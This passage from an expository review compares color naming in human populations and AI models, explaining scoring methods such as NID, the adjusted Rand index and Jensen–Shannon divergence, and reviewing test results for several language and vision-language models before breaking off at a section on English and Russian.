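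Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, found the same problem on the real grid. They built artificial systems that divide the grid into vertical strips by hue alone. These systems were slightly more convex than real languages, and a neural network learned them at least as well. But they were not especially efficient, and they do not look like human color vocabularies, which typically have words for dark and light. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, note that even a language with one word for all colors would be perfectly convex.

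Human color categories probably need to be convex, but convexity doesn't explain much about where their boundaries fall. Successful communication doesn't guarantee convexity, either. Zhang and her colleagues trained artificial speakers and listeners that communicated well even though their categories were far from convex.

### Many systems are efficient

Carlsson and colleagues show that many different systems can be efficient at the same level of complexity, so the theory only partly determines where boundaries should fall. They generated 800 artificial systems with three to ten categories by picking random chips as centers and assigning words to the other chips according to their distance from those centers. All of these systems were close to the efficiency limit, and they tended to be closer than real languages of similar complexity. Of the 800, 38% were unlike any language in the WCS,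 yet even these were, on the whole, more efficient than the real ones.

This seems to conflict with a check by Zaslavsky and her colleagues, whose random systems were less efficient than real languages, averaging 0.33 bits from the limit compared with 0.18. The results probably differ because Zaslavsky's random categories were stretched in arbitrary directions, while Carlsson's spread out evenly from their centers, and the formula for them closely resembles the one for an optimal speaker. Reasonably compact, well-spread categories may be enough to get close to the limit, regardless of exactly where their centers are.

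Something else must then help determine which efficient system a community ends up with, and one candidate is history. According to *Historical constraints on the evolution of efficient color naming* (2023), a language's existing color words influence which efficient system it moves to when it gains another term. Vocabularies that grow one word at a time therefore reach a smaller share of the possible efficient systems than vocabularies built from scratch. Two communities with the same eyes and the same needs could end up with different boundaries because they started from different words.

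An AI model need not share any of this history. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained networks to communicate about colors and found that they balanced accuracy and complexity much as human languages do. Carlsson and colleagues point out, however, that the networks' categories did not always resemble human ones. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) suggest using the IB principle to give machines human-like categories. This could steer a model away from inefficient categories, but the model could be closer to the efficiency limit than most human languages and still divide green from blue where no population in the survey does.

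## How to score a model's boundaries against a population's

A model's color naming can be as efficient as a human language's and still draw its boundaries in different places, so researchers also compare the two naming systems directly. The result depends on how they show the model each color, which answers they accept, what score they compute and which people they compare it with, and any of these choices can create or hide a mismatch.

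In an invented example, a strip of eight chips runs from clear green (chip 1) to clear blue (chip 8). Most people call chips 1 to 4 green and chips 5 to 8 blue. A model calls chips 1 to 5 green and the rest blue. It agrees with most people on seven of the eight chips, or 87.5%, even though it misplaces the strip's only boundary.

### Showing a color to a model

Speakers in the WCS looked at physical chips, but a language model that accepts only text needs a description of each chip, usually in numbers. RGB numbers give the amounts of red, green and blue light a screen should emit, each from 0 to 255. A hex code writes the same three numbers in base 16, so (46, 139, 87) becomes #2E8B57. CIELAB numbers describe the color by how it looks to people. Models that accept images can get a plain colored square instead.

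These formats identify the same color, but models do not handle them equally well. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, gave the 330 chips to 39 models as RGB numbers, and also as images if the model accepted them. When they gave the four best models CIELAB numbers instead, the color maps became much noisier and less like English. Someone who had tried only CIELAB might have concluded that these models had never learned English color boundaries. Small changes in wording also matter, as putting "rgb=" before the numbers could improve OLMo 2's answers. Switching from text to images did not improve the match with English among models whose naming systems already had a complexity of roughly 3 bits or more.

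A model can also match human color names by recalling memorized pairs of codes and names. The code #2E8B57 is the standard web color "sea green", and the two probably appear together many times in a text model's training data. The model could therefore name that chip correctly even if it has learned little about how the color relates to its neighbors. Showing the chip as an image rules out this shortcut, but a mismatch could then come from the model's vision component.

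The human boundaries are uncertain too. For *Studying the Effect of Globalization on Color Perception*, Niedermann, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) collected color names online in 22 languages from people using their own uncalibrated screens. If the screens differ at random, the population's boundaries will look more gradual than they are, and if most of the screens are too blue, the measured boundaries will shift.

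### Which names count

Imel and Zaslavsky let models choose only from 14 English terms, taken from the most common names in Lindsey and Brown's American data. Niedermann and colleagues instead asked people and OpenAI's GPT-4 for any single everyday word. GPT-4 generally used more color terms than people did.

Suppose a model freely naming the chips on the eight-chip strip says "green" for chips 1 to 3, "teal" for chips 4 and 5, and "blue" for chips 6 to 8. It has two boundaries, and neither is where people put theirs. If the same model may say only "green" or "blue", it might call chip 4 green and chip 5 blue, which would match people exactly. A fixed list can therefore hide a difference in vocabulary. Free naming can make a model look wrong because it was more specific than the people in the comparison. It is safest to give people and models the same instructions.

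Researchers also have to clean both sets of answers in the same way. Niedermann and colleagues replaced compounds such as the Dutch "donkerblauw" (dark blue) with the main color word, generally dropped words that appeared fewer than five times in total, and merged other rare words with common ones used for the same chips. They could not do this for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, because they had only one answer per chip. Some of GPT-4V's extra categories may therefore be rare words that the cleaning would have removed.

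With a fixed list, researchers can also skip the written answer and compute how likely the model is to continue the prompt with each allowed word. Imel and Zaslavsky did this for the models whose weights are public. The method always produces a color map, even for a model that would have given an irrelevant reply. Many of the base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, produced maps with no coherent categories. These models may have no usable color boundaries, or they may not have processed the prompt as a question about color. OLMo 2 improved after the "rgb=" hint, which suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

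### One answer or many

One answer per chip is enough to draw a mode map but not to estimate a naming system. If a model would say "green" 52% of the time and "blue" 48% of the time, its most likely answer alone makes it look certain. Niedermann and colleagues had this limitation with GPT-4V, but they took 50 samples per color from GPT-4. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) collected 100 answers per color from each model in their main test of 957 colors.

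However, 50 answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from 50 people. People's answers differ because their habits and eyes differ, while a model's answers vary partly because of its temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks a less likely word. Raising the temperature can bring the proportions closer to the human ones without moving any boundary on the mode map. At a temperature of 0.7, GPT-4 still gave far fewer different words per chip than people did.

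The order of the questions could also matter. WCS speakers named all the chips in one session and could remember their earlier answers. Imel and Zaslavsky asked about each chip in a separate prompt, so the models could not compare a borderline chip with the one before it.

### Comparing two maps

The percentage of matching chips is easy to understand, but it overstates agreement. A model that calls the whole strip green still agrees with people on half of it. The percentage also requires the model and the people to use the same words, so it cannot compare a model answering in English with speakers of Himba. Two common scores avoid both problems by comparing how the model and the people group the chips.

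Normalized information distance (NID) measures how well one grouping predicts the other. Pick a chip at random, and let $A$ be its category in the human map and $B$ its category in the model's map. The entropy $H(A)$ is the uncertainty about the human category, in bits, and the mutual information $I(A;B)$ is how much of that uncertainty disappears once we know the model's category. Then

$$\text{NID} = 1 - \frac{I(A;B)}{\max\big(H(A), H(B)\big)}$$

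NID is 0 for identical groupings and 1 for unrelated ones, and researchers often report $1-\text{NID}$ so that higher is better. On the strip, people divide the chips four and four, so $H(A) = 1$ bit. The model divides them five and three, so $H(B) \approx 0.95$. People call every chip that the model labels "blue" by the same name, but there is a one-in-five chance that they call a chip it labels "green" "blue". The mutual information is about 0.55 bits, and $1-\text{NID}$ is also about 0.55.

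The adjusted Rand index (ARI) looks at pairs of chips. The eight chips form 28 pairs. People and the model both put 9 of these pairs in one category and both separate another 12, so they agree on 21 of 28, a Rand index ($\text{RI}$) of 0.75. If we shuffled the chips at random while keeping the sizes of the categories, the average Rand index would be 0.505. The adjustment subtracts this chance level:

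$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{RI} - \text{E}[\text{RI}]}{1 - \text{E}[\text{RI}]} = \frac{0.75 - 0.505}{1 - 0.505} \approx 0.49$$

One misplaced chip in eight therefore reduces both scores to about half. The drop is steep because the strip is short. On an 80-chip strip with the boundary one chip off, $1-\text{NID}$ would be 0.92 and the ARI 0.95.

Here are the scores for some other models naming the same strip:

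| Model's names | Chips that match | $1-\text{NID}$ | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 green, 6–8 blue | 0.875 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 1–4 and 8 green, 5–7 blue | 0.875 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 1–4 blue, 5–8 green | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1–4 green, 5–6 blue, 7–8 navy | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 1–3 green, 4–5 teal, 6–8 blue | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| All green | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A different word for every chip | at most 0.25 | 0.33 | 0 |

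The top two models get identical scores, although one is slightly off at the boundary and the other calls the clearest blue chip on the strip "green", because neither NID nor the ARI accounts for which chips look alike. The scores also don't depend on the words, so a model that swaps "green" and "blue" everywhere gets a perfect score. Researchers need this property to compare languages, but in a test within one language they should also check that the words match.

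The last row shows that $1-\text{NID}$ is not corrected for chance. A model that gives every chip its own name scores 0.33, even though it has no categories. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2010), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, recommend NID as a general-purpose measure, partly because it is a true distance and makes good use of the range from 0 to 1. But they also stress the need to correct such measures for chance, especially when there are few items per category. With 330 chips and a dozen terms, the bias should be modest. It could matter more under free naming, where a model may use dozens of rare words, so the ARI or a chance-corrected NID is safer there.

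### Comparing how people and models hesitate

Both scores, as defined above, start from mode maps and so leave out disagreement. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the full proportions for each chip. Let $P$ be the distribution of words that people use for the chip, $Q$ the model's distribution, and $M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$ their average. Then

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 D[P \,\Vert\, M] + \tfrac12 D[Q \,\Vert\, M]$$

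where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if the proportions are the same and 1 if people and the model never use the same word.

Take the borderline chip from the earlier example, which 13 of 25 people call green and 12 call blue. A model that always outputs "green" gets a divergence of 0.30, and one that always outputs "blue" gets 0.33. These scores are similar because each model always gives one answer, while people split almost evenly. If 23 of the 25 people had said "green", the model that always outputs "blue" would get 0.79.

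The divergence works only with a shared vocabulary, because it treats "teal" and "turquoise" as completely different answers even if people and the model use them for the same colors. An average over all 330 chips can also look low because most chips are far from any boundary, so it helps to report the borderline chips separately. Zaslavsky and colleagues compare naming systems across vocabularies with gNID, a version of NID that works with graded naming. Their average difference of 0.18 between real and optimal naming systems is a gNID score.

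### Why focal colors are not enough

Another approach is to measure how far apart people's and models' focal colors are. The usual measure is the color difference $\Delta E$, which in its simplest form is the straight-line distance in CIELAB:

$$\Delta E = \sqrt{(\Delta L^*)^2 + (\Delta a^*)^2 + (\Delta b^*)^2}$$

Unlike NID, $\Delta E$ distinguishes small errors from large ones. But Zaslavsky and colleagues point out that CIELAB distance tracks perceived difference mainly for nearby colors, so the exact size of a large $\Delta E$ is not very informative.

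The larger problem is that matching focal colors don't guarantee matching boundaries. Suppose people and the model both choose chip 2 as the best green and chip 7 as the best blue. Then $\Delta E$ is zero for both words, but each could place the boundary anywhere between those two chips. If every chip took the name of the nearest focal color, the boundary on an evenly spaced strip would fall between chips 4 and 5. People's categories need not follow that rule, since one word can cover a wider range than its neighbor.

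Results for real models show a similar gap. Gomez-Villa and colleagues asked six small vision-language models to name color chips in one word. Accuracy ranged from 0.83 to 1.00 on 111 highly saturated chips from a study of human focal colors, and from 0.64 to 0.83 on the full grid of 330 chips. One model, GLM4.1V, named all 111 chips correctly but scored about 0.77 on the full grid, below two models that had made mistakes on the easier set. The answer key for the full grid came from two computational models of human color naming, so some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the key.

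Researchers also need to ask models for focal colors the same way they ask people. In their main test, Gomez-Villa and colleagues counted a color as focal if a model gave it the same name in a large enough share of 100 trials. When they required all 100 answers to agree, GLM4.1V still had focal colors for 24 names and Qwen2.5 for only 2. This method measures consistency, but many colors can get the same name every time without being the best example of it. The result also depends on the model's sampling temperature.

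### Why efficiency is not enough

The distance from the IB limit, $\varepsilon$, measures how much less efficient a naming system is than the best possible system. It doesn't compare the system's categories with any population's, so two systems can have the same $\varepsilon$ but different boundaries.

In the eight-chip strip, for example, a boundary after chip 3 is the mirror image of a boundary after chip 5. If the chips are evenly spaced and people need to refer to them equally often, the two systems have exactly the same complexity, accuracy and distance from the limit. But they score only 0.36 on $1-\text{NID}$ and 0.14 on the ARI when compared with each other.

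The irregular shape of the real color grid rules out exact mirror images, but Carlsson and colleagues found efficient artificial systems that they counted as unlike any surveyed language, each with a gNID of at least 0.29 from the closest language. Imel and Zaslavsky therefore report both $\varepsilon$ and $1-\text{NID}$ for each model.

### Comparing internal geometry

Researchers can compare the internal representations behind color names as well as the names themselves. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a review, separates three goals: measuring how similar two systems are, bridging them by mapping their representations into a shared space, and making them more similar by changing at least one of them. Psychologists usually have to infer people's representations from behavior such as naming or judging similarity. With a model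 whose weights are public, researchers can also record the activations, the lists of numbers the network computes for each color.

Activations and human judgments are in different units, so researchers compare the relations between colors. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), they compute how different each pair of colors is within the model, do the same for people, and correlate the two lists of differences. Eight chips give 28 differences, and the 330-chip grid gives 54,285.

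Centered kernel alignment (CKA) works with two tables of features, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per color. After subtracting each column's average, the linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and stays the same if we rotate either set of points or enlarge it uniformly. To include people, researchers need coordinates for the colors, either from CIELAB or from a method that turns similarity judgments into positions.

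Neither RSA nor CKA measures where boundaries fall. If people and the model both space the eight chips evenly along a line, RSA and CKA give a perfect score of 1, whether the model's "green" ends at chip 4 or chip 5. On the full grid, most pairs of chips are far apart, so a model can score well by getting the broad arrangement right, even if it is wrong about the neighboring chips at a boundary. Conversely, two systems can arrange colors quite differently but give them the same names. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that closer representational alignment does not always produce more similar behavior.

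### The human ceiling

A model's score is hard to interpret until we know how well people match each other. To find out, researchers can divide the speakers at random into two halves, make a map from each half, and score one map against the other. The average score over many random divisions is the human ceiling.

Suppose people are almost evenly split on how to name chip 5 on the strip. If we divide the speakers into two halves, one half's map might put the boundary after chip 4 and the other's after chip 5. The two maps would then score 0.55 against each other on $1-\text{NID}$, the same score as the model that seemed poor. If the halves almost always agree, the model's 0.55 is a real failure.

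Split halves tend to underestimate how reliable the full sample is, because each half has fewer speakers and so gives a noisier map. The effect is large when there are few answers per chip. Niedermann and colleagues showed each person only 50 chips and got about 13 answers per chip on average, which leaves six or seven in each half. A fair test should therefore score the model against the half-samples too, rather than compare its full-sample score with a ceiling computed from halves. The ceiling also varies by language. In that data set the split-half ARI averaged 0.69 but was 0.42 for Korean, so a single pass mark for all languages would be a mistake. If a population contains several motifs, its halves may also agree on a map that merely blends them.

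Another way to set a ceiling is to leave out one person at a time and check that person's answer against everyone else's. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) did this in *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, using the reverse of a naming task. People saw a word, such as "banana", and picked the best match from the 480 colors on a game board. The researchers then tested 162 CLIP-type models, which learn to match images with text. An answer counted as a failure if it fell outside the region expected to contain 95% of human answers.

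For plants, people failed 13% of the time when judged against other people, while one family of models, SigLIP, failed only 3% of the time. People's answers scatter around a center, and a model that always picks that center will never fail, so a lower failure rate does not make a model more humanlike than people. "Ceiling" is therefore a slightly misleading word for the human baseline, since a model can beat it by giving more typical answers than people do.

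Alabau-Bosque and colleagues also tested each model's five best-matching colors together, and failure rates rose to 40–70% in many cases. They conclude that the models miss the secondary associations people have with a word. The failure rates support this less strongly than they seem to, because the statistical test compares the average position of the five colors with the average human answer, so it can detect a wrong center but not a wrong spread. The five top-ranked colors are also not a random sample of what the model would answer.

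### Fitting a model to people before scoring it

Researchers often adjust a model's features to predict human data before they score the model, which usually improves the score. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested whether the model with the best adjusted score is the one most like the source of the data.

They used a collection of about 4.5 million human judgments in which people saw three photographs of objects and picked the odd one out. For each of 20 vision models, they took its table of image features $X$ and learned a matrix $W$ that stretches and mixes those features. The similarity between two images is the corresponding entry of $S = (XW)(XW)^\top$, and the model picks image $a$ as the odd one out of $a$, $b$ and $c$ with probability

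$$p(a) = \frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T} + e^{S_{ac}/T} + e^{S_{bc}/T}}$$

So $a$ is the likely choice if $b$ and $c$ resemble each other. The number $T$ controls how random the answers are. Avitan and Golan set $T$ to make the models as inconsistent as people, whose answers matched the majority of other participants 67.8% of the time.

The researchers then replaced the human answers with artificial ones generated by one fitted model, and tested whether their method could identify that model among all 20. Each of the 20 started again from its original features and learned a new $W$ from the artificial answers. The model that had generated the answers should have predicted new ones best. Even with millions of artificial judgments, the method identified it less than 80% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing, and the errors consistently favored some models over others.

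Ordinary overfitting does not explain this, because Avitan and Golan scored predictions on images left out of the fitting. They traced the errors mainly to the fitting itself, which changes the geometry of each model's features, and to differences in how many independent dimensions the fitted features use. More flexible fitting improved the predictions but made the models harder to tell apart. Avoiding fitting does not fully solve the problem either. In earlier simulations they describe, CKA, which requires no fitting, ranked the correct network first when it was among the candidates, but did not distinguish well between broad families of networks when the correct network was missing.

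These experiments used photographs of objects, but the danger is probably at least as great for color. Suppose a researcher learns a linear map from a model's 4,096 features to the eleven basic English terms. The map has about 45,000 adjustable numbers, and the WCS grid has only 330 chips. On the eight-chip strip, such a map could easily learn to put the boundary after chip 4 even though the model itself labels chip 5 "green". This would show that the features contain enough information to draw the human boundary, which is a success at what Muttenthaler and colleagues call bridging. Researchers should not report it as a measurement of where the model's own boundary lies.

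It makes sense, then, to score the model's unadjusted answers first and report any fitted score separately. When researchers want to know which of several fitted models is most like people, they can test their method with the same kind of simulation, using artificial color names, to check that it picks the right model when the answer is known. Choosing a prompt is also a mild form of fitting. Someone who tries RGB numbers, hex codes, images and several wordings, then reports whichever comes closest to English, has used the human data to select the result. Choosing the prompt on one set of chips and scoring the model on another would reduce this bias.

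## What models do when asked to name colors in English

Imel and Zaslavsky tested 39 language models on color naming in English, in one of the largest tests of its kind. The models belong to six families: Google's Gemini and Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 and OpenAI's GPT-2. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the others from 2024 or 2025. The open models have from about 0.2 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts during training. Most come in two versions, a base model and an instruction-tuned model, which was trained further to follow instructions.

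For each of the 330 chips, the prompt contained the question "What color is this", three numbers and a list of 14 allowed words: the eleven basic terms plus peach, lavender and maroon. Teal was not on the list, so a model that would separate it from green and blue could not show this. The numbers were the chip's red, green and blue values as decimals from 0 to 1, roughly (0.74, 0.13, 0.20) for one red chip, but the prompt did not explain this. A text-only model therefore had to interpret the numbers as a screen color before naming it, which people looking at a chip do not have to do.

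### Size, instruction tuning and training time

Most of the models had less complex naming systems than English speakers do, as measured in the IB model. Gemini 2.0 Flash and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B came closest to the English map, and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B were reasonably close. Larger models generally matched English better than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models better than base models, but neither size nor instruction tuning was enough on its own for a close match. Even at around 15 billion parameters, some instruction-tuned models matched English poorly.

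No model matched English perfectly, but a second group of Americans wouldn't either. Imel and Zaslavsky score the models with $1-\text{NID}$ but do not compare those scores with the score a second group would get, so Gemini 2.0 could already match the American data about as closely as other Americans would.

Larger models might do better because they have learned more about color, or because they are better at interpreting the prompt. Some evidence supports the second explanation. In an early trial, Imel and Zaslavsky let the open models answer freely, repeating each prompt up to ten times until the model gave an allowed word. Only Llama 3.3 70B gave usable answers this way. And in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, the much smaller Mistral 7B had recovered the English system from hex codes. A small model can evidently learn a good deal about English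 color names, even if many fail this test.

OLMo 2's developers published copies of the model saved during training, which let Imel and Zaslavsky study how the ability develops. They tested the 32-billion-parameter base model at several points, this time labeling the numbers as RGB. The match with English rose slightly toward the end of the first training stage, which used up to 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It then jumped after only 1,000 steps of the second stage, which used a smaller, curated collection of text that included examples of instructions and answers.

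Those 1,000 steps were probably too few for the model to learn most of the English boundaries. More likely, it already had much of the information and became better at using it to answer a question. But the curated text could also have contained unusually good material on color, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Numbers and images

Even the four best models did much worse with CIELAB numbers than with RGB numbers. Both describe the same colors, and a standard formula converts one into the other, but what the models had learned about RGB apparently did not carry over to CIELAB.

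Images avoid this problem, and eight of the instruction-tuned models accept them. Imel and Zaslavsky found that images could help models with very simple naming systems, but not models whose systems carried more than roughly 3 bits of information, the amount in a choice among eight equally common words. With only eight models, the exact cutoff is uncertain. Still, trouble reading the numbers probably doesn't explain the better models' remaining differences from English, since those differences persisted when the models were given images.

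### A map like Mayoruna's

Some models produced coherent maps that did not look much like the English map. The maps of the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 32B, and of Qwen 2.5 VL when given images, looked more like the map of Mayoruna, one of the 110 languages in the WCS, spoken in the western Amazon. This is odd because the models were choosing among English words and had presumably seen very little text about Mayoruna color naming. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that such models may have a general bias toward human-like color categories even though they miss the particular distinctions English makes.

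The models are very unlikely to have copied Mayoruna, but the resemblance may have a mundane explanation. The comparison is based on how the mode maps look, and with 110 languages to choose from, a map with a few compact categories has a good chance of resembling one of them. Even among Carlsson and colleagues' randomly generated systems, 62% were fairly similar to at least one WCS language. The procedure that generated those systems did not imitate human speakers, except that it used a color space based on human vision.

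A model could produce a sensible-looking map with an even cruder rule, answering "red", "green" or "blue" according to which of the three RGB numbers is largest. Reds, oranges, pinks and most yellows would form one category, most greens another, and blues and many purples a third. Someone comparing this map with 110 languages might find a decent match, but the map would only reflect how screens encode color.

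If OLMo 2's map matched human languages better than its rotated versions did in the rotation test described earlier, coarseness alone could not explain the match, because the rotated maps are just as coarse. Imel and Zaslavsky ran this test only on the systems from their second study, in which models learned invented color words. Even a positive result would not rule out the largest-number rule, since rotating the rule's three categories would also move them away from the colors they fit. That would require comparing OLMo 2's map directly with maps made by such simple rules.

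For now, a coarse system is enough to explain the resemblance. A Mayoruna speaker uses the color words that the community has. The model, however, had 14 English words available and failed to use some of them as English speakers do, so its map is still wrong as an answer to a question in English.

### Typical colors and the rest of the grid

Gomez-Villa and colleagues tested six open vision-language models from 2024 or 2025, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They did better on 111 typical chips, scored against human data, than on the full grid, scored against the output of two computational models of human color naming. One of these, NICE, imitates early stages of human color vision. The other, the Benavente model, uses mathematical functions to calculate how strongly a color belongs to each basic category.

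| Model | 111 typical chips, human data | Full grid, NICE | Full grid, Benavente |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4.1V 9B | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Molmo 7B | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| JanusPro 7B | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The full-grid scores include the typical chips, so they understate how much worse the models did on the others. If the computational models name the 111 typical chips as people do, GLM4.1V matched the computational models on only about two thirds of the remaining chips. By the same calculation, the share ranges from about half to three quarters across the six models.

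Many of the remaining chips lie near boundaries, but some are just pale or dark. The answer keys may also exclude names that people would accept. For instance, a key limited to basic terms gives no credit for "teal" or "maroon", so some of the models' errors could be reasonable names.

People also disagree more outside the typical colors, so the question is how large a drop one should expect from a person. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 98% of people use the most common name for each of the 111 typical chips and 70% do so for each of the other 219. A randomly chosen person would then match the map of most common names on

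$$\frac{0.98 \times 111 + 0.70 \times 219}{330} \approx 0.79$$

of the chips. In that case Molmo, at 0.82 or 0.83, would match the map slightly better than a typical person, and Qwen 2.5, at 0.65, would be clearly worse. The real percentages could be higher or lower, and the way to find out is to score individual people against the same answer keys.

A model and a person could get similar accuracy scores but differ from the map in different ways. Some people extend green a little into blue and others extend blue a little into green, while a model might always extend green too far. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish these patterns, but only the model's errors would mislead everyone in the same direction.

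Such one-sided errors also appear in the reverse task, in which people and models pick a color for a word. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues found that the CLIP-type models they tested often defaulted to blue when a word had no obvious color, as with many abstract words. Models trained on carefully filtered data had fewer severe mismatches than models trained on huge unfiltered collections. This task tests associations rather than category boundaries, but the result suggests that the choice of training data can matter as well as model size.

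### Free naming of 957 colors

In their main experiment, Gomez-Villa and colleagues showed the models 957 colors, each as a plain square, and let them answer with any simple color name or description. The colors derive from a large online naming survey.

All the models shared 21 color terms: the eleven basic ones plus peach, magenta, lavender, teal, turquoise, olive, maroon, tan, coral and beige. These terms made up 67.7% of all answers. More than 88% of the answers from GLM4.1V and MiniCPM were shared terms, compared with about half for Qwen 2.5 and JanusPro. Most of the other answers were shared terms with a modifier, such as "light blue", rather than more specialized words such as "crimson".

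People go well beyond the eleven basic color categories found in human studies when they can choose their own words, so Gomez-Villa and colleagues exaggerate the difference between models and people by contrasting the 21 terms with those eleven. The Americans in Lindsey and Brown's free-naming task had 20 categories, and Mylonas, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Colour in Translation* that speakers need 47 names to cover the full range of colors in American English and 32 in British English. The figure of 21 counts only the words that every model used, so adding another model could lower it but not raise it. It therefore doesn't show that the models have smaller vocabularies than people.

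The free answers also show which properties of a color the models rely on. Gomez-Villa and colleagues calculated how much information hue, saturation and brightness each gave about the name. For the shared terms, hue accounted for 58% to 74% of the total, depending on the model. Brightness accounted for 31% in Qwen 2.5, about twice its share in the other models. The calculation favors hue somewhat, because it divided hue into 20 intervals and the other two properties into ten each.

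Green covered the widest range of hues in every model, while yellow and orange were narrow. This unevenness is not in itself an error, because people's color categories also differ greatly in width, as Kadyrgali, Toganas and colleagues (2026) found when they analyzed a large set of human judgments in *Perceptual Asymmetry Between Hue Categories*.

Another comparison used four sizes of InternVL, from 1 to 14 billion parameters, with the same component for processing images. Only the language component changed, so it must have caused the differences in which names the models used. The 21 common terms made up 73% of answers from the smallest model, 60% at 8 billion parameters and 79% at 14 billion. "Brown" fell from 10% of answers in the smallest model to 3% at 8 billion. These changes do not follow a steady trend with size, and they do not show whether the larger models' boundaries were closer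 to human ones.

### The same color on a different object

To see whether the results for plain squares carry over to objects, Gomez-Villa and colleagues rendered cubes, spheres, mugs, sofas, teddy bears and other 3D objects in all 957 colors. Shared terms made up 55% of Qwen 2.5's answers for the squares but 90% for the objects. InternVL3 used modifiers in about 54% of its answers for sofas and 6.4% for cubes.

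Perhaps models use terms like "light gray" for sofas because product listings do, while few people write about the exact shade of a cube. Rendering may also contribute, since highlights and shadows on three-dimensional objects give a sofa and a cube of the same nominal color different mixtures of pixels.

People's color vocabulary depends on the object too, at least in commerce. Yerkin, Kadyrgali and colleagues (2026) compared names used for cosmetics, Crayola art materials and cars in *Semantic Context Matters*. One brownish shade of orange, for example, can be called "latte" in cosmetics, "raw umber" at Crayola and "Merian Brown" on a car. Companies choose these names to sell products, so the names are not good evidence of what shoppers would call the same colors.

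None of these comparisons shows whether a boundary moves. A model that switches from "blue" to "light blue" is using a more specific name but still puts the color on the blue side of the boundary between blue and green. To test for a shift, researchers would need to show models colors between green and blue on different objects and check whether the most common name changes at the same point for each object.

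### Models released in 2026

Tests of newer models do not repeat the 330-chip task. In *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth*, Yue, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that accept images, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the leading closed models of April 2026. In one of the five tasks, the models named eight patches from a standard photographic color chart, choosing among the eleven basic terms. Each patch appeared under five simulated light sources.

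Under standard daylight, each model's names matched the answer key on only two or three of the eight patches. Nearly all the models missed yellow, purple and brown. It is hard to believe that these scores reflect the models' ability, because they would make the newest models much worse at naming colors than small open models from 2025.

The answer key is a more likely cause. Yue and colleagues used a standard dictionary of color names to give each patch the name of the nearest reference point in CIELAB, rather than asking people to name the patches. This method can produce the wrong name if one category is much wider than its neighbor, for the same reason that focal colors do not determine boundaries. People also find less vivid yellows difficult to name. Toganas and colleagues found that participants often called shades of yellow "brown", "mustard", "beige" or even "gray".

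Yue and colleagues acknowledge that without a human baseline they cannot say that the models do worse than people. They also used a single prompt, so they cannot tell how much its wording affected the names. Eight widely spaced patches are also too few to show where a boundary lies.

There is better evidence on how well recent models tell colors apart. *Vision Language Models Inherit Human Color Perception* reports more than 68,000 trials with Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B, in tasks such as finding the odd color out. A color-difference formula designed to match human vision predicted the models' performance better than distances between RGB values did, though performance deviated systematically from the formula's predictions when lightness varied. So these models seem to have trouble distinguishing roughly the same pairs of colors as people do. They could still put the boundary between green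 and blue in a different place, because the ability to tell two shades apart does not determine what each is called.

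## Whether a model's boundaries change with the language it is asked in

A model tested in English may draw its color boundaries differently when asked in Russian or Vietnamese. It could use one set of boundaries for every language and only translate the labels, in which case its French "bleu" would cover exactly the chips it calls "blue" in English. Or it could have learned a separate set for each language, with the boundaries where that language's speakers put them.

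A relabeled map groups the chips exactly as the original does, so the two would score 1 against each other on the adjusted Rand index (ARI). A lower score doesn't prove that the model has adapted to the second language, because it may just be worse at that language. To show adaptation to Russian, for example, the model's Russian map has to be closer than its English map to the map of Russian speakers:

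$$\text{ARI}(M_{\text{Russian}}, H_{\text{Russian}}) > \text{ARI}(M_{\text{English}}, H_{\text{Russian}})$$

Here $M$ is the model's map in a language and $H$ is the map of the people who speak it.

*Generating Bilingual Pragmatic Color References* (2018) used the 330 WCS colors to test a model trained on both English and Chinese color descriptions. The model could describe a color only when it was shown with two others, so the researchers put each color in ten random sets and averaged the word probabilities. The resulting maps showed a few signs of one language influencing the other, but kept the main contrasts between the English and Chinese color systems.

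### GPT-4 in English and Russian

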